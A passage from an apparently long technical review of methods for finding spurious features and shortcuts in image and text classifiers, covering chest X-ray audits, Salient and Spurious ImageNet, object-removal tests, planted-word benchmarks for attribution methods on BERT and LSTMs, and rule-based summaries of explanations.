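$$\rho = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{r=1}^{n} a_r s_r ,$$

and the region's contribution is $a_r s_r$. The table shows an invented example with four regions of a chest X-ray, where rank 1 is the most important. The leftovers are shown before rescaling.

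| Region | Baseline rank | Sex model rank | Audited rank | Sex model leftover | Audited leftover | Share of correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base of lungs | 1 | 3 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 5% |
| Breast tissue | 2 | 1 | 1 | −1.5 | −1.2 | 45% |
| Top of lungs | 3 | 4 | 4 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 45% |
| Shoulders | 4 | 2 | 3 | −0.5 | −0.4 | 5% |

The partial correlation is 1 because the audited network always departs from the baseline in the same direction as the sex model. The breast tissue contributes strongly because both networks rank it higher than expected from the baseline. The top of the lungs contributes just as much because both rank it lower. A bright region on OSCAR's map can therefore be one that the audited network ranks low, so anyone reading the map should check the rankings too.

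Achara and colleagues tested OSCAR on faces (CelebA), chest X-rays from Stanford (CheXpert) and brain scans (ADNI). They made sex a shortcut by choosing the training images. Of the 10,000 X-rays used to train the audited network, 4,975 showed women with pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) and 4,975 showed men without it. Only 25 showed women without effusion, and 25 showed men with it. The ranges in the table cover different ways of dividing the images.

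| Dataset | Task | Partial correlation, ResNet-50 | Partial correlation, InceptionV3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | Blond hair | 0.96–0.97 | 0.85–0.86 |
| CheXpert | Pleural effusion | 0.90–0.92 | 0.76–0.80 |
| ADNI | Alzheimer's disease | 0.89 | Not tested |

As Achara and colleagues added images that broke the pattern, the correlation fell towards zero for X-rays and became negative for faces. They suggest that the cue is spread out in X-rays, perhaps as the shadow of breast tissue, but confined to certain parts of the face in CelebA. They admit that the networks may not actually work this way.

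OSCAR also distinguishes networks that rely on a patient's sex from those that only encode it. A simple classifier predicted sex from the internal features of the biased X-ray ResNet-50 with an AUC of 0.924, but it did almost as well (0.909) on the balanced baseline. Both networks therefore encoded sex, but the OSCAR correlation was much higher for the biased one.

OSCAR doesn't require anyone to recognise the cue by eye, but users have to suspect that sex is a shortcut and have a sex label for every training image. They also need enough data to train a reasonably balanced baseline, which may itself retain some of the shortcut. The images have to be aligned so that a given square covers the same part of the body in each, and the heatmaps have to be faithful. Since OSCAR works on the dataset as a whole, it can miss a shortcut that affects only a few patients.

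The result is still a correlation, and two networks can use the same region for different reasons. Achara and colleagues came closest to a counterfactual test when they used OSCAR's maps to weaken suspect regions inside the audited networks and strengthen regions tied to the task. For the ResNet-50 trained on faces, accuracy on the worst combination of sex and hair colour rose from 20.8% to 74.8%, while shuffled maps left it at about 21%. For X-rays, worst-group accuracy rose only from 25.9% to 30.3% with ResNet-50 and fell slightly with InceptionV3. The experiment confirms that the maps found something important in faces but gives little support for them in X-rays, where invisible cues are the main concern.

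### Cues that nobody planted

A patient's sex is a natural feature of an X-ray, but Achara and colleagues created its correlation with the disease. Two studies from 2026 look at cues that were already in clinical data. *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* (2026) describes a method for ranking the visual concepts a model uses. When the researchers prompted a model to separate normal from abnormal CheXpert images, one of the top concepts was "wiring", which responded to pacemaker wires and heart monitor leads. They call this an obvious shortcut, because the wires show that a doctor already suspected illness. This is debatable for this prompt, since one could reasonably call a chest with a pacemaker abnormal.

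Chest drains are a clearer case. Doctors insert these tubes to treat a collapsed lung, so a classifier that detects the drain finds patients who have already been diagnosed. In *Look What the Probes Dragged In!*, Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026) studied MedCLIP, a model trained on X-rays and medical reports. They used probes rather than heatmaps, attaching small classifiers to 17 points in the model's image network. The last probe detected collapsed lungs slightly better in X-rays with drains (AUC 0.840) than in those without (0.812). Among patients without a collapsed lung, the probes in the later layers were also more confident when the X-ray showed a drain. Pedersen and colleagues take this as a sign of a localised shortcut, but their confidence measure is only the distance from a 50% prediction, so it does not show whether a drain pushed the prediction towards "collapsed lung".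 Testing that would take an edit like the marker swap.

The drain labels were also unreliable. People had labelled drains in the X-rays that showed a collapsed lung, but a network had labelled the rest. It labelled 46% of those as having drains, which seems very high. It also missed drains in three of the five X-rays that Pedersen and colleagues looked at.

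## ImageNet: searching a thousand classes for spurious features

Achara and colleagues had to specify a possible shortcut, the patient's sex, before they could test for it. ImageNet, the standard benchmark for image classifiers, has too many possible shortcuts for that approach. It contains 1,000 classes with about 1,300 training photographs each, and few people could guess what tends to appear alongside the objects in classes as varied as drake, seat belt and freight car. Two research groups therefore first found the internal features that contribute most to a network's score for each class, then asked people what those features respond to.

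### Asking people what a neuron responds to

Singla and Feizi (2021), in *Salient ImageNet*, divide the visual features of a class into core features, which are always part of the object, and spurious features, which often appear with it but are not part of it. For "drake", the bird's head is core and the water is spurious. They looked for both kinds among the 2,048 neurons that feed the output layer of a ResNet-50. If $\phi_j(x)$ is the activation of neuron $j$ on image $x$ and $w_{kj}$ is its weight for class $k$, the neuron adds $w_{kj}\phi_j(x)$ to the class score. They averaged this contribution over the training images that the network assigned to the class, and kept the five neurons with the highest averages.

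An earlier method picked neurons by how well they predicted the network's mistakes. Singla and Feizi avoided this because a shortcut may cause no mistakes in the training images.

They also chose an adversarially robust network, one trained to withstand small changes designed to fool it. Neurons in such networks tend to respond to things people can recognise. For each neuron, workers on Mechanical Turk saw the five photographs that activated it most, heatmaps of where it was active, and copies of the photographs in which a program had amplified whatever the neuron responds to. The copies help when a heatmap is ambiguous. For example, one heatmap covered both a cougar and some wires, and the amplified copy showed that the neuron responds to the wires. Five workers then judged whether the feature belonged to the main object, a separate object or the background, and the majority decided.

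The first study covered 232 classes, mainly ones on which several networks had especially high or low accuracy. The workers judged 1,160 neurons and called 160 of them spurious, spread over 93 classes. For "space bar", "miniskirt" and "seat belt", all five neurons were spurious. Spurious neurons were more common in fourth and fifth place than in the top three, so a longer list would probably have included more. In *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet*, Singla, Moayeri and Feizi (2022) extended the search to all 1,000 classes and counted 630 spurious features out of 5,000, in 357 classes. One neuron, which probably responds to mountains, was spurious for "ski" and "marmot" but core for "valley" and "volcano".

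These labels show what a robust network's neurons respond to, but not whether an ordinary network relies on the same things. To find out, Singla and Feizi took the 65 training images of a class that most activated a neuron, added random noise to the region its heatmap marked, and measured how far an ordinary ResNet-50's accuracy fell. They used noise rather than a black patch because a network that has never seen black patches might fail for that reason alone. On drakes, the network's accuracy was 95.4% without noise. Noise on any spurious region, such as the water, lowered accuracy by at least 41.5 percentage points, while noise on any core region lowered it by at most 4.6.

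The drake is a striking but atypical case. In 34 of the 93 classes, noise on some spurious region reduced accuracy by at least 20 points more than noise on some core region. This standard is lenient because it compares the most damaging spurious region with the least damaging core region. Averaged over all classes, four ordinary networks lost about as much accuracy from noise on spurious regions as from noise on core ones. Singla and Feizi conclude that the networks do not distinguish between the two. Another possible explanation is that noise disrupts these networks wherever it falls.

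Singla and Feizi acknowledge that their method may miss spurious cues that have no location in the picture, such as a person's gender or race, because neither the heatmaps nor the amplified pictures can show them. DeGrave and colleagues had the same problem with the brightness of X-ray borders.

### When a bird feeder is enough

A spurious feature can contribute to a score without doing much damage. For example, a network that recognises hummingbirds by their shape might become slightly more confident near a feeder, much as a person would. *Spurious Features Everywhere* (Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues, 2022) calls a spurious feature harmful only if it triggers the class by itself, as when the network predicts "hummingbird" for an image of a feeder with no bird.

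To find such features, they replaced single neurons with combinations of neurons. Let $\psi(x)$ be the list of all the neurons' contributions to the score for class $k$, and let $\bar\psi$ be its average over the training images of that class. Principal component analysis finds directions $v_1, v_2, \ldots$, all at right angles to one another, along which the contributions vary most from image to image. The score then splits exactly into

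$$f_k(x) = c_k + \sum_l \alpha_l(x), \qquad \alpha_l(x) = \langle \mathbf{1}, v_l\rangle\,\langle \psi(x) - \bar\psi,\, v_l\rangle,$$

where $c_k$ is the average score of the class's training images, $\mathbf{1}$ is a list of ones, and the angle brackets multiply two lists entry by entry and add up the results. Each $\alpha_l(x)$ is the contribution of one component to the score of one image.

In an invented example, the class "hummingbird" has four training photographs, one of which shows a feeder. One neuron responds to the bird and two respond to the feeder.

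| Photographs | Bird neuron | First feeder neuron | Second feeder neuron | Score | Feeder component |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With feeder (one) | 6 | 4 | 4 | 14 | +6 |
| Without feeder (three) | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 | −2 |
| Average of all four | 6 | 1 | 1 | 8 | 0 |

Salient ImageNet ranks neurons by average contribution, which would put the bird neuron first and the feeder neurons far behind. But the bird neuron does not vary, so the first principal component consists of the two feeder neurons together. The feeder feature is harmful in this example because a feeder with no bird would score 8, more than a hummingbird with no feeder.

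Conversely, a cue that is equally strong in every training photograph of a class does not vary, so it is absorbed into $c_k$ and missed, though ranking by averages would reveal it.

For each class, Neuhaus and colleagues took the 128 components with the most variation. For each component, they started with a plain grey image and changed it, within a limit, to maximize the component's contribution. They kept the ten components whose images the network most confidently assigned to the class. If such an image shows a feeder and no bird, the feeder is probably harmful. This step also needs a robust network, because images generated with an ordinary one would be meaningless noise.

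One machine-learning researcher then looked at the ten generated images for each class, the training photographs that scored highest on each component, and the heatmaps for those photographs. This took about 45 seconds per class, or 13 hours for all of ImageNet. A second person checked the 337 components the first had marked as spurious, and 322 remained, in 233 classes. For comparison, five workers had to judge each of the 5,000 neurons in the extended Salient ImageNet.

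The components also revealed spurious features that the neurons had not. Salient ImageNet lists no spurious features for 46 of the 100 classes that Neuhaus and colleagues examined further, including "hummingbird". The top five neurons for that class responded to similar photographs, none of which suggested that the feeder was a spurious feature. For "groom", the workers had labeled three neurons spurious and one core, although almost the same photographs activated all four.

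### Photographs of the feature without the object

Neuhaus and colleagues tested whether a feature triggers a class by looking for real photographs that contain the feature but not the object. They ranked the nine million pictures in OpenImages, a public collection, by the component's contribution and examined the top ones. For "hummingbird", they found 77 pictures without a hummingbird that four networks all classified as one. Many showed red flowers, so the team added pictures of feeders from Flickr. Some of the feeders had bees on them, and the networks still classified these pictures as "hummingbird", although "bee" is also an ImageNet class. Graffiti similarly triggered "freight car", and eucalyptus leaves triggered "koala".

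The ordinary ImageNet test set doesn't reveal these errors, but it does reveal others. For example, networks mistake many fountains for fireboats because both produce jets of water, and the jets are more common in the training photographs of fireboats than in those of fountains.

Neuhaus and colleagues built Spurious ImageNet by collecting, for each of 100 classes, 75 photographs that show a spurious feature without the class object. They measure a network's reliance on the feature with an AUC, which here is the chance that the network gives the class a higher probability on a test photograph of the real object than on a photograph of the spurious feature alone. A network that ignores the feature should score 1. The table gives averages over the 100 classes.

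| Network | Training | ImageNet accuracy | Average AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 57.4% | 0.630 |
| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet | 84.8% | 0.803 |
| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet-21k, then ImageNet | 87.0% | 0.910 |
| ViT-L CLIP | Two billion captioned web images, then ImageNet | 88.2% | 0.912 |

For the robust ResNet-50, the AUC for "flagpole" was only 0.279, so the network usually gave a higher "flagpole" score to an image of a flag without a pole than to an image of a real flagpole. ImageNet-21k is a larger version of ImageNet with many more classes, including "flag" and "bird feeder". Training on it probably helps because the network learns to treat flags and bird feeders as separate objects.

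The AUC does not measure how often such mistakes happen in everyday use, because the photographs in Spurious ImageNet were selected to score high on the suspect component and to be misclassified by at least two of four chosen networks. In a smaller test without this selection, Neuhaus and colleagues gathered ten pictures of hummingbird feeders without consulting any network. The robust ResNet-50 classified six of them as hummingbirds, with an average hummingbird probability of 0.57 across the ten. When they removed the component's positive contribution from the score, the number fell to three and the average probability to 0.13. Ten pictures are a small sample, but the result is direct evidence that the component caused many of the errors.

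A model with a good AUC can also make many errors. A ConvNeXt-L pre-trained on ImageNet-21k had an AUC of 0.93 for "quill", yet it classified more than 70% of the pictures of handwriting as quills. It usually gave "quill" a higher probability for real quills than for handwriting, but handwriting was still often enough to make "quill" the top prediction.

The distinction between harmful and harmless does not settle whether a feature is legitimate evidence. Singla and colleagues point out that the flame of a burning match can be bright enough to hide the matchstick, which makes the flame the best evidence available. Relying on the flame would still be harmful if it led the network to classify a candle as a matchstick. A feature can also cause errors without being harmful in this sense. A network that needs water to recognise a drake will miss a drake on a lawn, even if water alone never makes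 it predict "drake". Detecting that fault requires removing the feature while keeping the object.

### Hiding the people beside the tennis rackets

Plumb, Ribeiro and Talwalkar (2021), in *Finding and Fixing Spurious Patterns with Explanations*, looked for spurious features using COCO, a collection of everyday photographs in which people have outlined the objects. They trained a ResNet-18 to identify the objects in a photograph. To test whether it used the presence of people to detect tennis rackets, they took photographs containing both and covered the people with grey boxes, leaving the racket visible. The model's prediction for "tennis racket" changed 63% of the time.

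A grey box could change the network's answer whatever it covers, so Plumb and colleagues measured how often hiding an object changed the answer across all pairs of objects. The average was 10%, so the boxes alone are unlikely to explain the 63%, although a person covers more of a photograph than most objects do. In unedited photographs, the network detected 86.6% of the rackets when people were present and 41.2% when they weren't. Rackets without people may be harder to see for other reasons, but that objection doesn't apply to the grey-box test, so the two results together are strong evidence that the network relies on people to detect rackets.

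Plumb and colleagues repeated the test for about 2,700 pairs of objects. For 29 pairs, hiding the second object changed the network's prediction for the first at least 40% of the time. For example, the network relied on dining tables to detect forks and treated a cat as evidence against a tie.

The dataset's statistics would not have revealed some of the 29 pairs. People appear in 54% of all COCO photographs and in 54% of those with a toothbrush, yet the network relied on people to detect toothbrushes. Plumb and colleagues also built training sets in which 13 pairs of objects were correlated to varying degrees, but for five of the pairs even a strong correlation only slightly reduced the network's accuracy on balanced data.

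One photograph, of a person with a racket, shows why Plumb and colleagues preferred removing objects to reading heatmaps. When they removed the person, the network no longer detected the racket, and when they removed only the racket, it still reported one. Yet a gradient heatmap of the photograph could easily lead a viewer to conclude that the network ignored the person. The 63% figure also summarizes many photographs, whereas a heatmap explains only one.

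The test covers only objects that somebody has outlined, so it would not have found the water around the drakes unless someone had marked it. *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks* (2021) describes the opposite edit, which works on ImageNet. The researchers pasted a suspected pattern onto photographs of other classes to see whether the network would switch to the class associated with the pattern. This requires no object outlines, but it does require a suspected pattern, which the neurons or components can supply.

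Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, give a further reason to edit the picture itself. They ran a network on an image and on a copy without a certain cue, such as the background. At one layer at a time, they replaced the network's internal values at the cue's location with the values from the copy, then let the network finish. If $z$ is the original score, $z^-$ the score of the copy and $z_l$ the score after a replacement at layer $l$, the share of the cue's effect that the replacement undoes is

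$$W_l = \frac{z - z_l}{z - z^-}.$$

Suppose removing the background lowers the score from 10 to 6, and a replacement at an early layer lowers it to 7. The replacement accounts for 3/4 of the drop, so $W_l$ is 3/4. Wang and Lu found that this share stays high in the early layers and falls sharply later, after traces of the cue have spread to other parts of the image. By then, changing the values at the cue's original location no longer removes its influence. Heatmaps such as Grad-CAM usually come from a late layer, so they could mark where a cue has spread instead of the cue itself. Covering the cue in the photograph avoids this problem.

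### What newer models show

Models trained on billions of captioned images have replaced many of the networks studied in 2021 and 2022. One of these models, CLIP, can classify a photograph by comparing it with the names of the classes, with no further training. *From What to How* (Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues, 2025) tested several versions of CLIP on spurious features, including 50 from Spurious ImageNet. Classifying by name was more robust than training a linear classifier on CLIP's image features, and larger versions did better. Singla and colleagues had found in 2022 that CLIP was highly susceptible to spurious features when it classified by name, but they measured accuracy after adding noise outside the object. Because the tests differ, both findings may be right.

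Larger models do not reliably handle two simultaneous shortcuts better than smaller ones. Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026), in *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, tested 194 public models with up to 3.6 billion parameters. One test used UrbanCars, a set of composite pictures in which both the background and a nearby object can suggest the wrong type of car. They scored each model by its accuracy on the combination of car, background and object where it did worst. Model size correlated clearly with ImageNet accuracy (a rank correlation of 0.68) but hardly at all with this score (0.05). Three models with ImageNet accuracies between 83% and 85% scored 86.4%, 73.6% and 31.2%.

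With two types of car, 31.2% is worse than guessing, so that model's errors are systematic. These errors may not all come from the background or the nearby object, since a model that favours one type of car would also do badly on its worst group. The training data mattered more than size. Models trained on a filtered collection of about two billion images averaged 78.7%, against 54.1% for models trained on an unfiltered collection of similar size.

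Newer models may no longer fall for some familiar shortcuts. *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* (2026) reports that DINOv2, ViT and SigLIP did not seem to learn the link between water and waterbirds in a standard dataset. The researchers had planned to use this shortcut in an experiment but had to drop it. The paper mentions this only in passing and did not test it systematically, but it suggests that passing an old benchmark is little evidence that a model avoids shortcuts the benchmark does not contain.

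The least visible cues may be the hardest to remove. Photographs carry faint traces of the camera and of JPEG compression. Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) found in *Invisible Shortcuts* that these traces correlate weakly with the classes in ImageNet and somewhat more strongly with those in ImageNet-21k. Networks trained on ImageNet-21k were also more sensitive to the traces. The larger dataset, which helped with flags and feeders, therefore seems to have made this problem worse.

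To check the cause, Stojnić and colleagues recompressed the ImageNet training images so that the JPEG settings correlated with the class to varying degrees. The stronger the correlation, the more the compression interfered with the network's recognition of objects. When the correlation was strong, accuracy fell on ordinary test images but rose on test images compressed the same way as the training images.

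Such traces, like the sharpness of the COVID-19 X-rays, are hard to show in a heatmap, and people would not recognise them in the most activating photographs either. Dreyer and colleagues did find one diffuse cue that was visible, a red tint in the background. They trained a classifier on CLIP-based features to detect melanoma, a skin cancer, and one of the internal features that counted most against melanoma responded to this tint. When they reddened the test images, accuracy on melanomas fell from 80.5% to 59.9%, while accuracy on other lesions rose from 68.1% to 82.8%.

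## Text classifiers: whether word scores find known shortcuts

A spurious feature in a text is often a word, which an attribution can identify directly, whereas a bright patch on an image heatmap could mean water, a texture or a tint. But as with photographs, reading explanations one at a time reveals only a few of the cues a classifier uses. In *Identifying and Mitigating Spurious Correlations for Improving Robustness in NLP Models*, Wang, Sridhar and colleagues (2021) therefore gathered word scores over whole datasets and then tried to separate the shortcuts from the genuine words automatically.

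### Gathering word scores over a corpus

Their classifiers were versions of BERT, and their word scores came from attention weights, which BERT uses to combine information from a text's words into the summary it classifies. They multiplied each word's attention weight by the probability of the predicted label, made the result negative for negative predictions, and averaged each word's results over the dataset. They also lowered the scores of rare words, which can get a high average by chance.

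The resulting list mixes good reasons with bad ones. For SST-2, a set of sentences from film reviews, it began with "terrific", "impeccable" and "exhilarating", which a sentiment classifier ought to use. To separate out the shortcuts, Wang and colleagues ran the same classifier on a second dataset, rescaled the scores on each dataset to run from 0 to 1, and ranked the words by the difference

$$\Delta_t = \tilde I_t^{A} - \tilde I_t^{B},$$

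where $\tilde I_t^{A}$ is the score of word $t$ on the first dataset and $\tilde I_t^{B}$ its score on the second. Suppose "Spielberg" scores 0.9 on film reviews and 0.1 on restaurant reviews, while "terrible" scores 0.9 and 0.85. The differences are 0.8 and 0.05, so "Spielberg" goes to the top of the list of suspects and "terrible" to the bottom.

This works only if the second dataset lacks the shortcut. A classifier that relies on ratings such as "7/10" may do so in any collection where reviewers write ratings, and the difference will then be close to zero. The comparison can also flag a legitimate word as a shortcut. "Ambitious" is a real reason to think that a film review is favourable, but it hardly ever appears in restaurant reviews, so its score differs between the datasets just as the score for "Spielberg" does.

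To remove words like "ambitious" from the list of suspects, they replaced each suspect with synonyms or related terms from public databases, in every text that contained it, and measured how much the classifier's accuracy changed. They reasoned that a good classifier should treat a genuine word and its synonyms alike, so they dropped suspects whose replacement made little difference. In one complaint about a kitchen product, changing "bread" to "loaf" turned the prediction from negative to positive. This counterfactual test can miss a shortcut that also applies to the replacements. For example, a classifier that treats every famous director as a sign of praise will not change its prediction when "Cameron" replaces "Spielberg".

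Nobody knew the true shortcuts in these datasets, so three crowd workers judged each word. They saw sample sentences and said whether the word determined the sentiment, and if it did not, it counted as a shortcut. The table gives the share of the top 50 words that counted as shortcuts.

| Reviews | After scoring | After comparing datasets | After replacing words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film sentences (SST-2) | 2% | 4% | 32% |
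| Yelp | 18% | 30% | 56% |
| Amazon kitchen products | 78% | 100% | 100% |

Scores from integrated gradients did about as well as attention, with final figures of 34% for SST-2 and 60% for Yelp.

Even after all three steps, two thirds of the suspected shortcuts from SST-2 were words that people considered good evidence. The kitchen list looks perfect, with brand names such as Pyrex and Cuisinart near the top, but the workers judged only whether a word was legitimate evidence, not whether the classifier relied on it. When Wang and colleagues hid the confirmed shortcuts in the training data and retrained the kitchen classifier, its accuracy on reviews containing those words stayed at 99.15%, so the brand names can't have added much to the rest of the review. The Yelp figures are harder to interpret because that classifier was trained on film sentences, not Yelp's labels, so it cannot have learned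 from those labels that "patio" or "burgers" goes with a good review.

A test on biographies is more convincing because the shortcut was known. The task was to tell surgeons from other physicians. Earlier researchers had removed 90% of the female surgeons and 90% of the male non-surgeons from the data to encourage reliance on gender. They had also listed words a fair classifier should ignore, such as "she", "his" and "mrs". Twelve of the listed words occurred in the data, and the method ranked six of them among its ten most suspicious words and nine among its top 50.

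Wang and colleagues describe their method as automatic, though *UNMASK* counts it among those that still need a person to identify the shortcuts.

### Planting a shortcut to know the right answer

The choice of scoring method matters more for a single prediction. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) shows a film review in which one method gives the word "eastwood" the highest score, another gives it the lowest and a third gives it a middling one. A developer who suspected that the classifier relied on names could find evidence for or against this, depending on the method.

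To learn which methods to believe, they planted shortcuts in real data. They invented words that occur nowhere in the dataset, inserted them at random places in copies of existing texts, and set the labels of those copies according to the invented words alone. The altered copies made each dataset 20% larger. There were three kinds of shortcut:

- **Single word.** One invented word means label 0 and another means label 1.
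- **Word in context.** The same two words determine the label only if a third invented word is also present.
- **Ordered pair.** Both words appear, and the one that comes first determines the label.

Filippova and Ebert (2022) give an example of the ordered pair in a shorter account of the work under the same title. "A charming and zeroa fun onea movie" has label 0 (negative) because "zeroa" comes first. "A charming and zeroa fun movie" keeps its original positive label because one invented word alone doesn't change the label. The training data included some texts with only one invented word so that the classifier could not treat every text containing an invented word as a special case.

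The next step was to check that the classifiers used the shortcut. On test sets in which every text contained it, they were right at least 99.7% of the time. Classifiers trained on the original data were right 50% of the time, so nothing else in those texts revealed the label. Sarpong and Commey consider the protocol important because it establishes what the model relies on, which can't be determined from people's opinions about the relevant words.

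Finally, they checked whether each method put the planted words at the top of its list. If the shortcut has $k$ words, the precision over a test set $D$ is

$$\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D} \frac{|\,\mathrm{top}_k(x) \cap \mathrm{planted}(x)\,|}{k},$$

the average share of planted words among the $k$ highest-scoring ones. For a two-word shortcut, a method that always finds one word and never the other gets 0.5. A second measure, the mean rank, records how far down the list one has to read to find every planted word.

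### The best method depends on the model

Bastings and colleagues ran the test on BERT and on an LSTM, an older kind of network that reads a text word by word. They used SST-2 (about 20 words per text), IMDB reviews (about ten times longer) and Wikipedia comments labelled as toxic or not. They tested several versions each of gradients, integrated gradients and LIME.

A network represents each word $i$ as a list of numbers $x_i$, so the gradient $g_i$ of the output with respect to that word is also a list, which has to be turned into one score. The score can be the length $\|g_i\|_2$, the mean of the entries of $g_i$, or the product $g_i \cdot x_i$, known as gradient times input. If $g_i = (3, -3)$ and $x_i = (1, 1)$, the length is about 4.2, but the mean and the product are both zero because the entries cancel.

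The table shows precision for four of the nine combinations of dataset and shortcut. The baseline for integrated gradients is a text of placeholder words. The LIME figures come from 3,000 altered versions of each text.

| Model and method | SST-2, single word | SST-2, ordered pair | IMDB, word in context | Toxic comments, single word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, gradient length | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.99 |
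| BERT, gradient mean | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.38 | 0.41 |
| BERT, gradient times input | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.35 | 0.41 |
| BERT, integrated gradients | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| BERT, LIME | 0.98 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 1.00 |
| LSTM, gradient length | 0.95 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.37 |
| LSTM, gradient times input | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.35 | 1.00 |
| LSTM, integrated gradients | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| LSTM, LIME | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.66 | 1.00 |

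The length of the gradient is clearly the best choice for BERT, although other researchers had considered it unsuitable because it is never negative and so can't show which label a word supports. On the LSTM, it usually finds only one word of a pair. Gradient times input is almost useless on BERT. On the LSTM, it finds every single-word shortcut, but its score drops to 0.35 when the shortcut needs a second word in a long review. A good result on one model or one simple shortcut therefore does not reliably predict results on others.

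Settings that users rarely think about mattered as much as the choice of method. With BERT and the ordered pair in SST-2, integrated gradients had a precision of 0.71 with one placeholder token as the baseline, 0.31 with zeros and 0.14 with BERT's padding token. Using 1,000 steps instead of 100 made little difference. For LIME with BERT on the ordered pair in IMDB, precision rose from 0.44 with 100 altered versions of the text to 0.70 with 1,000.

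It also mattered for integrated gradients, but not for the length of the gradient, whether the scores explained the predicted probability or the raw output before it becomes a probability. The chain rule explains why. If $\sigma$ is the function that turns the raw output $f$ into a probability, then

$$\nabla_{x_i}\, \sigma(f) = \sigma'(f)\, \nabla_{x_i} f .$$

The factor $\sigma'(f)$ is the same for every word in the text, so it cannot change their ranking. Integrated gradients sums gradients at many points between the baseline and the text, and the factor differs from point to point, so the ranking can change.

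Pezeshkpour and colleagues had found single-word shortcuts in SST-2 only 12% to 13% of the time. Bastings and colleagues attribute this to the earlier study's use of the mean to turn a list of values into a word score. Other failed searches for shortcuts may also show only that the developer chose the wrong way to calculate the score.

The figures come from one training run per classifier, and the planted cues are unusually strong because they determine the label whenever they apply. Every test text contained the shortcut, so the experiment measures how often a method finds an existing cue, but not how often it gives a false positive.

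### Scores when there is nothing to find

Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025), in *Explanation Bias is a Product*, trained BERT and the newer ModernBERT on sequences of 20 words or punctuation marks with random labels. Because there was nothing to learn, the classifiers did no better than chance. An unbiased explanation method should then give its highest score to each of the 20 positions equally often.

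Plain gradients strongly favoured the start of the text in ModernBERT classifiers trained on sequences of full stops and commas. Kamp and colleagues measured how far each method's scores were from an even spread across positions, on a scale from 0 to 1. In this case the distance was 0.66 for plain gradients and 0.07 for LIME. Plain gradients had the largest distance in five of the six combinations of model and dataset. Part of the bias may come from the networks rather than the method, but either way, someone who sees the first word of a review highlighted should check how often the first word is highlighted in other reviews.

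Gradients, the method that finds BERT's shortcuts most reliably, may therefore also give a word a high score when there is no shortcut. This is consistent with their success in the planted-word test, where the classifier had a strong cue to use.

*Which Modality Decides?* (2026) reports both missed shortcuts and false alarms for classifiers that take an image and a text. The planted cues included a line beginning "Site:" in the text, which raised the text's share of the attribution from 41.2% to 72.9%. The method flags an input if its attribution is unusual compared with a reference set. At a strict threshold, it caught 73.8% of the text shortcuts with no false alarms. At a looser threshold, it caught 81.0%, with false alarms on 4.4% of the clean inputs in one dataset and 6.7% in the other.

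### Actors' names and the inside of the model

In 2025, researchers looked inside the model for more realistic shortcuts, using actors' names in film reviews. They controlled the strength of each shortcut and checked its effect on the classifier's prediction. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026), which reuses the data, notes that an actor's name, unlike "zeroa", already has associations that a language model learned in its general training.

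The researchers examined the model's attention heads, the units within each layer that pass information between words. Certain heads focused on the names and pushed the model towards a label before it had processed the whole review. An ordinary word score gives only the size of a name's contribution, while the heads also show how the mistake happens. The researchers based a scoring method on this, head-based token attribution, which traces such early decisions back to the words that caused them.

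### From one explanation to a general claim

Suppose a method has correctly scored every word of one review. The developer still wants to know how the classifier behaves on other reviews, and people usually make that step by intuition. Zhou, Ribeiro and Shah (2022), in *EXSUM*, turn it into a claim that can be checked. (Ribeiro is also the first author of the LIME paper.)

In an example from Zhou and colleagues, a RoBERTa sentiment classifier correctly labels a sentence positive. The word "memorable" has a Shapley-based score of 0.48, the highest in the sentence, and "for" has −0.02. A reader might conclude that the classifier gives strongly positive words high scores and ignores words like "for". Zhou and colleagues state the first part as a rule that every word more positive than "memorable" in the dataset's sentiment ratings has a score between 0.48 and 1. They then measure three things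 about this rule.

- **Coverage** is the share of all words in the dataset to which the rule applies.
- **Validity** is the share of those words whose scores fall in the stated range.
- **Sharpness** is one minus the chance that the score of a random word would fall in that range, so a vague rule has low sharpness.

The rule covers 1.6% of words and has a sharpness of 99.8%, but it is right only 3.1% of the time. For it to be right 90% of the time, the range has to be widened to between −0.01 and 1. Sharpness then falls to 28.6%, because about 71% of all words, whatever their meaning, have scores in that range. The rule about "for" does better but is still unreliable, since scores for stop words such as "the" and "of" lie between −0.05 and 0.05 only 64% of the time.

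The 3.1% partly reflects a strict rule, which treats the score of "memorable" as a minimum for every stronger word. "Memorable" was the top word in its sentence, and few people would use its score that way. A more cautious reader might conclude only that strongly positive words seldom count against a positive verdict. That conclusion roughly matches the wider range and holds about 90% of the time, but it is also true of most other words, so it is not very informative.

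Reading more explanations helped only to a limited extent. Zhou and colleagues simulated a user who draws rules from 1, 10 or 30 explanations. Rules drawn from one explanation varied greatly and were often wrong. With ten, the only kind of rule that was right more than 80% of the time gave a range of scores for stop words, fitted to the scores in a random sample. Rules based on prior beliefs about how a sentiment classifier should work did badly.

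They then spent about three hours writing nine rules, using a program to tune the ranges. Together, the rules covered every word and were right 89.4% of the time on new sentences, but ranges that wide would be right about 75% of the time for scores drawn at random. The exercise also showed, unexpectedly, that stop words tended to have positive scores, apparently because hiding them makes a sentence ungrammatical and the classifier gives ungrammatical sentences more negative predictions.

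One high score for "Spielberg" is therefore weak evidence about the next review that mentions him. A developer could turn the suspicion into a rule, such as "his name scores above 0.2", and count how often it holds across all the reviews that contain the name. The average scores of Wang and colleagues partly do this, but they hide the spread. A word that always scores 0.2 has the same average as one that scores 0.8 in a quarter of its reviews and 0 in the rest. Even a rule that holds in every review can mislead, because it is checked against the method's scores, which may be wrong.

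### Showing people internal features instead of words

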